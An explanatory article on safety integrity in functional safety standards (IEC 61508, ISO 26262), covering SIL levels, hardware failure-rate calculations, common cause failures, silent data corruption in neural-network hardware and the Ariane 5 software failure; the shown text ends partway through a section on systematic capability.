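# Safety integrity in functional safety standards, from hardware failure rates to learned components

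## What safety standards mean by integrity

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. Such equipment includes a controller that opens a valve before a vessel bursts, a railway signal, and the circuit that fires an airbag. The main international standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It has seven parts and covers any industry that uses electrical, electronic or programmable devices for protection. The process, machinery, nuclear and car industries have their own standards derived from it.

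Designers of a protective device have to decide what it must do and how likely it must be to do it. Safety integrity is the standards' term for that likelihood, and much of IEC 61508 is about how to specify it, achieve it and show that a system has it.

### Hazards and safety functions

Part 4 of the standard defines its vocabulary. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), a draft of that part, defines harm as physical injury or damage to people's health, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk, so some risk can remain. A tolerable risk is one that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society.

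Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, found this hard to take literally. More than 5,000 people a year were dying on German roads at the time, a yearly risk of about 1 in 15,000 for each person, and Germans kept driving. If that counts as acceptance, roads in Germany and everywhere else are safe by definition, however many people die on them. The objection is fair but has limited practical effect, because designers rarely have to work out society's values themselves. They usually take a target from the law or a regulator. Brazendale (1995), writing from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explained in *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector* that the draft standard left the appropriate level of safety open because that was a legal issue.

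Engineers add safety functions to equipment that would otherwise pose more than the tolerable risk. A safety function is a specified action that brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular hazard arises. The IEC (2022) gives an example in its overview of the standard: a valve should open in 2 seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar, to keep the vessel from rupturing. A sensor measures the pressure, a logic solver (usually a small industrial computer) compares it with the limit, and the valve, called the final element, opens.

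The IEC adds that the function must meet safety integrity level 2 with a risk reduction of 150, so it may fail on about one demand in 150. Rausand explains in *Reliability of Safety Systems* that functional safety needs both hazard analysis, to determine what the function must do, and risk assessment, to determine how reliably it must do it. A valve protects nobody if it is set to open at the wrong pressure, however well made it is, or if it is set correctly but has rusted shut.

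### How protection fails

Integrity concerns dangerous failures only. If valve Y sticks shut, the vessel has lost its protection and the failure is dangerous. If the valve opens at normal pressure, production stops but the vessel does not burst, so engineers call that a safe failure. *Definitions and Terminology*, a glossary for safety engineers, classes a failure as dangerous if it makes keeping the system running substantially riskier. This also covers a failure that creates a hazard by itself, such as a motor drive that starts a machine while someone is cleaning it.

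Some dangerous failures, called random hardware failures, come from physical decay. Contacts corrode, springs weaken and insulation breaks down. These processes run at different speeds and parts differ slightly, so nobody can tell when a particular valve will stick, but the failure rate across thousands of valves is steady enough to estimate. The IEC describes these failures as occurring "at predictable rates but at unpredictable (ie random) times".

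Other failures, called systematic failures, come from a mistake in specification, design, code or manufacture that is present in every copy of a system. If a programmer types 26 bar instead of 2.6, the valve will stay shut at 2.6 bar on every demand, in every plant that runs the program, and fitting a new valve of the same type will not help. A systematic failure recurs whenever its triggering conditions recur, with a probability of 1 according to a technical report quoted in the IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*. The only way to eliminate it is to change the design, the manufacturing process or the procedures. The mistake may go unnoticed for years if its trigger is rare. A duplicate channel gives no protection if it runs the same faulty program.

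The IEC counts any failure of a safety-related system that is not a random hardware failure as systematic, so the category includes operating and maintenance mistakes as well as design flaws.

Real failures do not always fit neatly into one category. Ladkin describes the interlock meant to keep a Boeing 767's thrust reversers from deploying in flight. In May 1991 a reverser deployed in flight on a Lauda Air 767, which crashed in Thailand. Nobody knew of any way the interlock could fail until later tests examined its rubber seals. The tests showed that the seals grew brittle with age and could shed hard particles, which could stop a valve from closing fully. The seals decayed physically, as hardware does, but the designers had also chosen a material whose decay could defeat the interlock.

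### Why computers forced the issue

The IEC recalls that designers in the 1970s concentrated on random hardware failures. Process plants used mechanical devices for protection, along with electrical relays, which are simple enough for an engineer to work through the ways they can fail. Microprocessors were cheaper and could do more, but they had far too many possible states to test them all. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Electrical, Electronic and Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Control Systems* (2011), early installations in the 1980s suffered from poor planning, inadequate safety requirements and weak procedures for checking software.

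The HSE responded early with a booklet, *Microprocessors in Industry*, in 1981, and published fuller guidelines on programmable electronic systems in 1987. Brazendale reports that feedback on the guidelines showed a demand for a generic standard. The IEC began drafting one under the number 1508. The HSE also analysed 34 incidents involving control systems. It traced 44% of them primarily to the specification, 15% to design and implementation and 6% to installation and commissioning, so the primary cause of well over half was present before the system entered service. Brazendale warned that the sample was too small to be statistically significant but noted that software studies had similar findings.

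The IEC published the first edition of IEC 61508 in stages between 1998 and 2000, and a second in 2010. By May 2002, the standard had replaced the HSE's guidance in Britain, according to Process Engineering's *Safety standards* (2002). The IEC is still developing a third edition.

### The definition and its two halves

Part 4 defines safety integrity as the probability that a safety-related system satisfactorily performs its required safety functions "under all the stated conditions within a stated period of time". The probability applies only to those functions, and only in the conditions the designers have stated, such as a temperature range or a level of electrical interference. It also covers a stated period, because hardware can deteriorate over the years.

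The current definition uses "specified" where the 1997 text used "required". The change may be trivial, but under a strict reading, a system could have perfect integrity while lacking a safety function that its specifiers forgot. The IEC does not seem to intend this, because it lists omissions from the safety requirements as a source of systematic failure.

In its notes to the definition, the IEC instructs users to include all causes of failure that lead to an unsafe state, such as hardware failures, software failures and electrical interference. It then divides safety integrity into hardware safety integrity, which relates to random hardware failures in a dangerous mode, and systematic safety integrity, which relates to systematic failures in a dangerous mode. Engineers can usually quantify the first but not the second, even though the IEC defines safety integrity as a whole as a probability.

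### What integrity is not

Integrity is close to reliability, and the IEC describes the definition as focusing on how reliably the system performs its safety functions. Ordinary reliability, however, counts every failure, including harmless ones. A car that often fails to start in the driveway is unreliable but endangers nobody, whereas brakes that fail even once can cause a crash. Reliability figures also tend to omit systematic failures; the ILO Encyclopaedia points out that the mean time between failures usually reflects only random hardware failures.

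Availability is the share of time for which something is ready for use. For a protective function that rarely has to act, availability is nearly the same as integrity, but the function's integrity can conflict with the availability of the plant it protects. Brazendale gives figures from the draft standard for systems that all meet level 2. A single channel with good self-diagnosis needs a full inspection every 6 months and shuts the plant down needlessly about once every 1.6 years. With two channels, either of which can trigger a shutdown, inspections can be 36 months apart, but a false shutdown occurs about every 0.8 years.

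Safety is broader than integrity. Ladkin observes that functional safety at a level crossing covers whether the barriers come down and the lights flash when a train approaches. Lead in the barriers' paint could also harm people, and improving how the barriers operate would not change that.

In computer security, integrity means that nobody has altered data without permission. A pressure reading can travel from sensor to controller unaltered, with a valid digital signature, and the safety function can still fail because the valve sticks. The IEC refers readers to the separate IEC 62443 series and ISO/IEC 27000 family for security requirements.

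### The four levels

IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the most demanding. How engineers measure a level depends on how often the safety function is needed.

Many safety functions go unused for years. British trains have a lever that the driver must hold down, and the emergency brakes come on if the driver collapses and lets go. Ladkin estimates that demands on this function arise less than once a year across the whole railway. In January 2003 a driver in New South Wales had a heart attack, the equivalent device did not apply the brakes, and seven people died. A function is in low-demand mode when demands come no more than once a year and, in the IEC's 1997 text, no more than twice as often as the proof test, the periodic inspection that reveals hidden faults. Engineers measure the integrity of such a function by its probability of failure on demand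 (PFD), averaged over the interval between proof tests. *Concepts and Requirements*, lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), explains that PFD is the probability that the system is in a failed state at a given moment, whether or not a demand arrives then.

In high-demand mode, demands on the safety function come more than once a year. In continuous mode, the function keeps the equipment safe continuously, as the electronic control of an aircraft's flight surfaces does. A dangerous failure in continuous mode causes a hazardous event almost at once, and in high-demand mode the next demand will probably arrive before anyone has found the fault and made the equipment safe. Inspection offers little help in either case, so the useful measure is the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour (PFH).

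| SIL | Low demand: PFD | Equivalent risk reduction | High demand or continuous: PFH | Average time between dangerous failures at that PFH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | over 10,000, up to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | about 11,400 to 114,000 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | over 1,000, up to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | about 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | over 100, up to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | about 114 to 1,140 years |
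| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | over 10, up to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | about 11 to 114 years |

The risk reduction is 1 divided by the PFD. The two sets of bands match at one demand a year, where the modes meet. At that rate, a function with a PFD of 10⁻² lets through 10⁻² accidents a year. A year has roughly 10,000 hours, so this is about 10⁻⁶ accidents an hour. The PFD and the hourly rate are each the upper edge of SIL 2 in their own column. The link was easier to see in the 1995 draft because the continuous column still gave rates per year.

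Lundteigen and Rausand's *Concepts and Requirements* places ordinary process shutdowns at SIL 1 or 2 and last-in-line functions, such as isolating an oil well, at SIL 3. Critical railway signalling often has to meet SIL 4. A SIL applies to a safety function, not a device. If a system performs several functions, the whole system must meet the most demanding level unless the functions are sufficiently independent.

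Ladkin objects to both ends of the SIL scale. He cites Martyn Thomas, who pointed out that a function which may fail dangerously once in 10,000 hours falls below SIL 1 and so gets no guidance, though people may depend on it. At the top, the IEC does not let anyone claim a PFH below 10⁻⁹ or a PFD below 10⁻⁵ for a single system. This limit is a problem for large systems such as air traffic control, an example Ladkin takes from Derek Fowler, which has around a hundred independent subsystems. At 10⁻⁹ each, they add up to 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour, while a typical target is 10⁻⁸ or lower.

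### From a tolerable risk to a level

Suppose a process goes out of control once in 10 years, and each time a safety function must shut it down or people die. Suppose also that the tolerable rate for this accident is 5×10⁻⁵ a year, or once in 20,000 years. An accident needs a demand and a failed safety function together, so

accident rate = demand rate × PFD

and the largest acceptable PFD is

5×10⁻⁵ per year ÷ 0.1 per year = 5×10⁻⁴.

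The function may fail on at most one demand in 2,000, which is a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 5×10⁻⁴. That lies between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so the requirement is SIL 3. A function with a PFD of 9×10⁻⁴ would also meet SIL 3 but would allow nearly twice the tolerable accident rate, so designers have to keep the calculated figure as well as the level.

The result depends on the assumed demand rate. If the process went out of control every year, the limit would be 5×10⁻⁵ and the requirement SIL 4. Overestimating the reliability of the ordinary control system therefore makes the safety function look easier to build than it is. To limit this, the draft that Brazendale described did not allow anyone to assume that a control system would cause fewer than one demand in 10 years, unless that system had itself gone through the standard's process. The rate in this example is the lowest that rule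 would allow.

Other protection reduces the integrity required of the electronic function. If a mechanical relief valve would independently stop 99 out of 100 of these accidents, the electronic function needs a PFD of no more than 5×10⁻², which is SIL 1. The two must be independent because a blocked pipe that they share could disable both. For a function in continuous mode, rare demands don't reduce the requirement, because each dangerous failure leads more or less directly to the accident. The same tolerable rate of 5×10⁻⁵ a year then becomes a limit of about 6×10⁻⁹ dangerous failures an hour, which is in the SIL 4 band.

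The simple product also assumes that a demand is instantaneous. NTNU gives the example of a fire pump that fails to start 2% of the time. Once running, it fails at a rate of 0.01 an hour, and fires last 3 hours on average. The chance of failure in a fire is about 0.02 + 0.03, or 5%, and more than half comes from breakdowns after a successful start. If there is one fire every 20 years, a fire goes unextinguished about once in 400 years.

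### What the number covers

The limit of 5×10⁻⁴ came from a tolerable accident rate, and an accident is equally bad whether a corroded contact or a mistyped number caused it. The definition of integrity likewise covers failures from every cause, but the calculation engineers use to show that a design meets the limit is usually narrower. Lundteigen and Rausand present the bands as measures for random hardware failures and remark that PFD and PFH mainly cover hardware. Kenexis, a consultancy that performs such calculations, describes them as estimates of the probability of failure on demand due to random hardware faults.

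In the valve Y example, the program has 26 bar where it should have 2.6. An engineer could correctly add up the failure rates of the sensor, computer and valve and get a PFD of 3×10⁻⁴, but the true probability of failure at 2.6 bar would be 1. To claim SIL 3, the suppliers must therefore also meet that level's requirements for software and for systematic failures generally, which are mostly rules about how people specify, design, check and maintain the system. The standard's rating for this work is called systematic capability. It runs from 1 to 4 and has no failure rate attached.

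## How hardware failure rates are calculated and limited

A failure rate, written λ, is the average number of failures an item has per hour of operation. Electronic parts fail so rarely that engineers usually count in FIT ("failures in time"), where 1 FIT is one failure per billion device-hours. A part with λ = 10⁻⁷ per hour has a failure rate of 100 FIT. A company that ran 1,000 of them continuously for a year would accumulate 8.76 million device-hours and should expect about one failure.

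Most of these calculations assume that λ is constant. Real parts tend to fail more often when new, from manufacturing defects, and when old, from wear, so the constant rate describes the years in between. Under this assumption, the probability that a part fails within t hours is 1 − e^(−λt), or very nearly λt when λt is small, and a working five-year-old part is as likely to fail in the next hour as a new one. The mean time to failure is 1/λ, or about 1,140 years for a 100 FIT part. No valve or circuit board lasts that long, but the figure means that about one part in 1,140 fails each year, provided parts are replaced before they begin to wear out.

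### Which failures count

Suppose a shutdown channel, consisting of a pressure sensor, a computer and a valve, fails at a total rate of 2,000 FIT. Half of these failures are safe and the other 1,000 FIT are dangerous. Rausand splits the dangerous failures again, into those that automatic diagnostic tests detect and those that stay hidden. Diagnostic coverage is the detected share:

diagnostic coverage = dangerous detected rate ÷ total dangerous rate

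If the diagnostics detect 900 of the 1,000 FIT, coverage is 90% and the dangerous undetected rate is 100 FIT. Faults that only a proof test would find don't count towards coverage.

Some diagnostics compare a signal with its expected values. A sensor that normally sends 4 to 20 milliamps probably has a broken or disconnected wire if the current drops to zero. A sensor stuck at a plausible reading would pass that check, but comparing it with a second sensor could reveal the fault.

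Detecting a fault lowers the probability of failure on demand (PFD) only if someone acts on it. If a crew repairs each detected fault within 8 hours and the plant keeps running meanwhile, the 900 FIT of detected faults adds about 7×10⁻⁶ to the PFD. The undetected 100 FIT adds far more, because those faults can stay hidden until the next proof test.

### One channel

Let λ now stand for the dangerous undetected rate alone, and let T be the time between proof tests. Assume that each test finds every fault and that repairs are immediate. Just after a test, the probability that the channel is in a failed state is zero. It then rises in an almost straight line to λT just before the next test. Its average over the interval is half of that:

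PFD ≈ λT/2

For λ = 10⁻⁷ per hour and yearly tests, the PFD is 10⁻⁷ × 8,760 ÷ 2, or about 4.4×10⁻⁴. This is in the SIL 3 band and just meets the 5×10⁻⁴ limit for the runaway process in the earlier example. Testing every six months would halve the PFD, while testing every two years would double it to 8.8×10⁻⁴, which is too high for that process.

In continuous mode, the same channel has a dangerous failure frequency (PFH) of about 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is only SIL 2.

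### Two channels and a shared cause

A designer can install two such channels so that either one can shut the process down. If they fail independently, the probability that both are in a failed state t hours after a test is (λt)², and the average over the interval is

PFD ≈ (λT)²/3 ≈ 2.6×10⁻⁷

This is about 1,700 times better than one channel. (Simply squaring 4.4×10⁻⁴ gives too low an answer, because both channels are most likely to have failed at the same time, just before the test.)

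Hardly any real pair is that independent. The channels may share a power supply, a batch of seals or a technician who calibrates both of them wrongly. The usual model assigns a fraction of each channel's failure rate, β, to causes that disable both at once:

PFD ≈ ((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2

With β = 10%, the first term is about 2×10⁻⁷ and the second about 4.4×10⁻⁵. The second channel improves the PFD about tenfold instead of 1,700-fold, and nearly all the remaining risk comes from common causes. Making each channel's independent failures rarer would barely change the result. A third identical channel would barely help either, because this simple model assumes that a common cause disables every channel. *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021) adjusts β with a correction factor for other arrangements, such as two out of three.

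β was largely a matter of expert judgement in the oil industry until Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six installations. They counted failures as sharing a cause if similar components failed for the same root cause within a specified time. Their suggested values range from 11% for pressure safety valves to 20% for fire dampers, where an earlier handbook had used 5 to 7% for the same equipment groups. Applied to the example, these values give:

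| β | Source of the value | PFD of the pair | Gain over one channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Full independence | 2.6×10⁻⁷ | about 1,700 times |
| 5% | Earlier handbook, valves and dampers | 2.2×10⁻⁵ | 20 times |
| 10% | Assumed above | 4.4×10⁻⁵ | 10 times |
| 12% | Field review, shutdown valves | 5.3×10⁻⁵ | 8 times |
| 20% | Field review, fire dampers | 8.8×10⁻⁵ | 5 times |

Installations varied widely around these averages. Some had no common cause failures in certain equipment groups, while others had many. Hauge and colleagues therefore provide checklists for adjusting β to a particular plant, covering design, surroundings (such as corrosion and temperature) and how people operate and maintain the equipment. Many of these causes are human mistakes, so β includes some systematic failures in what is nominally a hardware calculation.

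### Limits on the architecture

According to NTNU, a design must satisfy architectural constraints as well as have a low enough calculated failure rate to claim a SIL under IEC 61508. These constraints depend on two properties of each subsystem. One is hardware fault tolerance, the number of faults the subsystem can have and still work. A group of three sensors that needs two working ones has a tolerance of 1. Two valves that must both close have a tolerance of 0, because the function fails if either valve does.

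The other property is the safe failure fraction, the share of all failures that are either safe or detected:

safe failure fraction = (safe rate + dangerous detected rate) ÷ total rate

Rausand gives the highest SIL that each combination allows. Low-complexity subsystems, such as relays, are those whose failure modes engineers fully understand. Complex subsystems include anything with a microprocessor.

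| Safe failure fraction | Low complexity, tolerance 0 / 1 / 2 | Complex, tolerance 0 / 1 / 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | SIL 1 / 2 / 3 | Not allowed / SIL 1 / SIL 2 |
| 60% to below 90% | SIL 2 / 3 / 4 | SIL 1 / 2 / 3 |
| 90% to below 99% | SIL 3 / 4 / 4 | SIL 2 / 3 / 4 |
| 99% or more | SIL 3 / 4 / 4 | SIL 3 / 4 / 4 |

If the example channel is treated as one complex subsystem, its safe failure fraction is (1,000 + 900) ÷ 2,000, or 95%. With no spare channel, it is limited to SIL 2, although its PFD is in the SIL 3 band.

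The process industry's standard, IEC 61511, has had similar minimum redundancy rules since its first edition in 2003. *SIS Design with Credible Failure Rates* (2023) attributes them to a lack of high-quality failure rates for devices. The safe failure fraction is a ratio, so it stays the same if every rate in an analysis is ten times too low, even though the PFD is then wrong.

The safe failure fraction can also rise without making the channel any safer. If a redesign adds 8,000 FIT of failures that shut the plant down needlessly, the fraction rises to 9,900 ÷ 10,000, or 99%, and the channel now qualifies for SIL 3. Its dangerous undetected failure rate is still 100 FIT, so it protects people no better than before, and it interrupts production far more often.

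### The three automotive metrics

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, also combines ratios with an absolute rate. It organises the analysis around safety goals, such as "the steering must not turn by itself", and gives each goal an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D. A single-point fault violates a goal directly and has no safety mechanism to cover it. If there is a mechanism, the faults it misses are residual faults. A latent fault goes unnoticed and does not violate the goal by itself, but it can do so in combination with a second fault.

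single-point fault metric = 1 − (single-point and residual rate ÷ total safety-related rate)

latent fault metric = 1 − (latent rate ÷ safety-related rate left after removing single-point and residual faults)

The third metric is the overall rate at which random hardware failures violate the goal. Infineon's *AURIX™ MCU*, a chip maker's guide to the analysis, lists the targets from the 2018 edition:

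| Metric | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric | at least 90% | at least 97% | at least 99% |
| Latent fault metric | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 90% |
| Overall random failure rate | below 100 FIT | below 100 FIT | below 10 FIT |

*Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (In Compliance, 2016) notes that the overall rate is required for ASIL C and D, recommended for B, and neither required nor recommended for A. Manufacturers can instead evaluate each possible cause of a violation separately. The article assumes a car runs for 9,500 hours in its life, so 10 FIT comes to about 95 failures over the lives of a million cars.

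One worked example is an electric power steering system. The circuit that drives the steering motor can fail by supplying too much current, which turns the wheels without a command. This failure has a rate of 28 FIT. A safety mechanism compares the measured current with the expected current and cuts the power through a relay if they differ too much. Under ISO 26262, such a check can be assumed to cover 90% of these failures, so 2.8 FIT remain as residual faults, over a quarter of the ASIL D budget. The other 25.2 FIT are dangerous only if part of the safety mechanism, such as the relay, has already failed, so the system tests the relay every time the car starts.

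The latent fault metric gives designers a reason to include that test. Suppose the relay failed unnoticed at 100 FIT and nobody ever tested it. The chance that it had already failed, averaged over the car's life, would be about 4.8×10⁻⁴, and the two faults together would add only about 0.01 FIT to the overall rate. A designer who looked at that rate alone could leave the test out.

A chip can meet the limit on the overall failure rate but miss the target for a ratio. Texas Instruments (2022) publishes figures for the TLIN1431-Q1, a chip for in-car networks. Its overall rate is 3.44 FIT, well under the limit of 10. But its safety-related failures total only 17.88 FIT, so its single-point fault metric is 80.77%, below even the ASIL B target. These figures cover the chip alone under Texas Instruments' assumptions, and a car maker can improve them with safety mechanisms elsewhere in the system.

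Diagnostic coverage strongly affects all of these results, and it is hard to measure on a large chip. Engineers measure it by fault injection, in which they deliberately introduce faults, usually in a simulation, and count how many the diagnostics catch. In *Complex Safety Mechanisms Require Interoperability and Automation For Validation And Metric Closure*, Cha, Garg and colleagues sampled 4,782 of about 636,000 possible faults in the processor and cache memory of an automotive chip. The diagnostics detected 65% of the sample. The team then excluded 733 faults, nearly all because no test could inject them, and classed another 575 as safe through formal analysis and engineering judgement. That left about 9% as residual faults, which would just meet a 90% target. In the chip's bus logic, the share of faults detected was 3%, 6% and 10% with three successive sets of test inputs on the same hardware.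 Low measured coverage can therefore reflect weak test inputs as well as weak diagnostics.

### How good the failure rates are

Every figure so far depends on λ, and published values of λ vary widely. The handbook by Ottermo and colleagues has one of the largest collections of field experience, covering more than 3 billion operating hours for equipment above the seabed at 54 oil and gas facilities, mostly Norwegian. Experts reviewed about 30,000 maintenance records by hand. But there was little operating data for the computers that make the shutdown decision, so their values relied particularly on expert judgement. One of the data sources mainly records failures found in scheduled tests, so it can understate the failure rate of equipment that also fails visibly between tests.

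According to a SINTEF handbook quoted in the trade magazine Control Global, manufacturers' estimates of dangerous undetected failure rates are often a tenth of those in generic handbooks, or less. If the example channel's true rate were ten times the assumed rate, its PFD would be 4.4×10⁻³ and it would drop from SIL 3 to SIL 2.

Part of the gap arises because field data and manufacturers' analyses count different failures. The same handbook estimated that random hardware failures make up only 30 to 50% of the dangerous undetected failures in sensors and valves. The rest are systematic, and a manufacturer's analysis of its own parts usually leaves them out. That omission would explain a factor of two or three, but not ten. It also means that two PFDs for the same valve may not be comparable, because one calculated from field data covers some systematic failures and one calculated from a parts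 analysis covers few or none.

Some low failure rates come from tests that don't suit the equipment. A manufacturer can open and close valves continuously until a tenth of them fail, then convert the number of cycles into an hourly rate. *Getting realistic failure rate data part 5*, from the consultancy exida, examines one such figure, 9.13×10⁻¹⁰ dangerous failures per hour, which assumes 10 cycles a year. It was one or two orders of magnitude lower than the rate in exida's own handbook. exida's *Who cares about field failure data?* explains that cycle tests suit machines, which move fast and mainly fail through wear. A shutdown valve may stand still for a year, and continuous cycling gives it no time to corrode or stick. exida sells a competing prediction method, but its objection is still valid.

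The second edition of IEC 61511, published in 2016, addressed such problems. According to Ottermo and colleagues, it requires credible, traceable data based on field feedback from similar devices in a similar environment. *New method for updating failure rates and proof test intervals* recommends that operators also verify the PFD regularly once a plant is running.

The formula λT/2 has a further weak point, which is the assumption that a proof test finds every fault. A test may show that a valve closes without showing that it seals against full pressure. Suppose the yearly test finds 90% of dangerous undetected faults and the rest stay hidden until the operator replaces the valve after 20 years. Then

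PFD ≈ 0.9 × λ × (1 year)/2 + 0.1 × λ × (20 years)/2 ≈ 3.9×10⁻⁴ + 8.8×10⁻⁴ ≈ 1.3×10⁻³

The function is now in the SIL 2 band. The 10% of faults that the test misses contribute more than twice as much to the probability of failure as the other 90%, and testing more often would not reduce that contribution.

Wear-out makes this worse because the failure rate λ itself rises in those later years. The seals in the Boeing 767 interlock grew brittle with age, which a constant λ could not have represented. Redundancy also helps less than the model predicts if both channels are the same age and wear out together.

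### Bit errors in neural-network processors

A neural network mostly multiplies and adds large arrays of numbers. These include weights, whose values come from training, and activations, which the network computes from each input. The chip stores both as bits, and a neutron from cosmic radiation can flip a bit without permanently damaging the chip. The effect depends on which bit flips. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7×10³⁸, while flipping the lowest fraction bit changes it by less than 1%.

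*Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) describes a test of a small neural network on a programmable chip in an intense neutron beam. A bit in its 32-kilobyte weight memory flipped about every 46 seconds. The network was using only 3.9% of those bits, so a bit in use flipped about every 20 minutes. Natural radiation is far weaker. At a common reference level of about 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour, the measured sensitivity corresponds to roughly 54 FIT for the whole memory and 2 FIT for the bits in use. The rate grows with the size of the memory, so if a network used 32 megabytes of the same memory without error correction, a bit would flip about once every two years, or about 55,000 FIT.

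Many bit flips do no harm. *ENFOR-SA* (2026), a fault injection study of the multiplier arrays in neural-network chips, notes that a corrupted number has no effect when the chip multiplies it by zero, and activations are often zero. Injecting faults only in software misses the masking that happens in hardware, so the results are less accurate.

Large chips also store extra bits with their data to correct single-bit errors and detect double-bit errors. This protection seems to work well. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) analyzes two and a half years of error logs from a supercomputer with 1,168 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most neural networks. Memory errors were more than 30 times rarer than errors in the rest of the GPU hardware. The least reliable part was a small control processor, and over 99% of its errors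 made the GPU unusable. Each machine was available 99.5% of the time, which means it was down for about 7 minutes a day. A car that can stop safely when its computer reports an error could cope with some of these failures, but the logs contain only errors that the system detected.

Sometimes a chip computes a wrong result without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. In a safety function, a wrong result that mattered would be a dangerous undetected failure. The best evidence comes from training large language models, because thousands of chips run together for weeks. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta's report that silent corruption interrupted the training of Llama 3 six times in 54 days. With about 16,000 GPUs, this comes to nearly 300 FIT per chip, counting only the cases that someone traced. The ASIL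 D budget for an entire safety goal is 10 FIT. Data-centre GPUs are not built to that standard, and processors that are have additional defences. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Andes D45-SE, a processor with an ASIL D certificate, whose two cores run the same instructions in step so that a mismatch reveals an error.

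To see what silent corruption does to a model, Ma and colleagues trained identical models on a healthy machine and on each of 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's checks. At worst, the calculated adjustments to the weights were off by 5.1%. During initial training, the loss, the error measure that engineers watch, looked the same on every machine while the weights increasingly differed. The team also trained an existing model further on a reading comprehension task. The version from the healthy machine answered 91% of test questions correctly. Most of the faulty machines produced models about as good, but the model from one scored zero. The experiment doesn't show how often corruption happens, because the team chose machines already known to be faulty. Some of the 15 had passed their initial checks and only became faulty after use in training.

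The corruption that does the most lasting damage may be the hardest to notice. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) injected faults into two small language models during training, flipping four bits in each of 100,000 numbers at 1% of the training steps. Most faults in the forward calculation caused a large jump in the loss that later faded. Faults in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine how strongly each word influences another, barely moved the loss at the time but left the largest errors at the end. To counter these faults, the team computed the queries and keys twice and compared the results, and used checks that need less computation elsewhere, which together slowed training by 2 to 7%. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) found, in simulations, that the effect depends on which bit, operation and stage of training the fault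 hits.

### The part of a learned component that the metrics cover

The ISO 26262 hardware metrics apply to the chips, memory and wiring that run a car's neural networks. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) has engineers calculate the hardware failure rates and compare them with the ASIL limits, but it uses a separate document, ISO/PAS 8800, for the networks that track objects by camera, radar and lidar. Andreasyan and colleagues likewise place perception failures outside ISO 26262's random hardware fault model and under ISO 21448. If a network mistakes a cyclist for a shadow while its hardware is working correctly, the error adds nothing to the FIT count, and every car with the same weights can repeat it.

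Corruption during training starts as a random hardware failure in a data centre rather than in the car. If it damages the weights and nobody notices, the manufacturer copies them into every vehicle. The car's diagnostics cannot detect the damage, because the chip processes the damaged weights without any hardware error.

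## How standards use development rigour to control design flaws

The formula λT/2 applies to parts that work when new and fail later. A design flaw is present from the start, and a proof test reveals it only if the test happens to reproduce the conditions that trigger it.

An identical spare channel does not protect against a software flaw. Both channels run the same software on the same inputs, so the share of failures from that flaw that disable both at once (β) is practically 100%.

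### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the inertial reference units, which measure the rocket's attitude and movement. The rocket had two units with identical hardware and software, one active and the other running alongside it, ready to take over.

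The fault was in software that aligns the unit while the rocket stands on the pad. Its results mean nothing after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight. On the earlier Ariane 4, this let engineers restart an interrupted countdown without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 kept the feature but did not need it. While the alignment software was still running in flight, it converted a value related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The value had never reached this limit so early in an Ariane 4 flight, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity faster. The conversion caused an error, and the unit reported a failure and shut down its processor, as its specification required.

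Linköping University's *Tema TTIT62* reproduces the board's chain of events. The backup unit had stopped for the same reason one 72-millisecond data cycle earlier, so the main computer could not switch to it. The computer read the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to full deflection.

Both inertial reference units on the first Ariane 5 flight switched themselves off although their hardware was working. Stopping a processor after any error is sensible if the cause is a random hardware failure, because a working backup can take over. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board blamed this design on a culture in the programme of addressing only random hardware failures. The Board favoured treating software as faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct.

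The developers had several chances to find the flaw. They identified seven variables whose conversion could fail but protected only four, partly to keep the computer's workload under 80%. They believed that the horizontal value had a large margin, but there is no evidence that anyone checked it against Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's requirements. Tests of the unit's resistance to its environment went beyond what the flight demanded, but none used a simulated Ariane 5 flight. In 1992, managers decided to replace the real units with software stand-ins in the full system simulation. These all concern how people specify, review and test a design, which safety standards regulate.

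### Systematic capability in IEC 61508

Under IEC 61508, the SIL of a function determines the systematic capability that its elements need. A SIL 3 function normally needs elements with systematic capability 3, whether they are sensors, computers or software. The required capability determines how developers must work.

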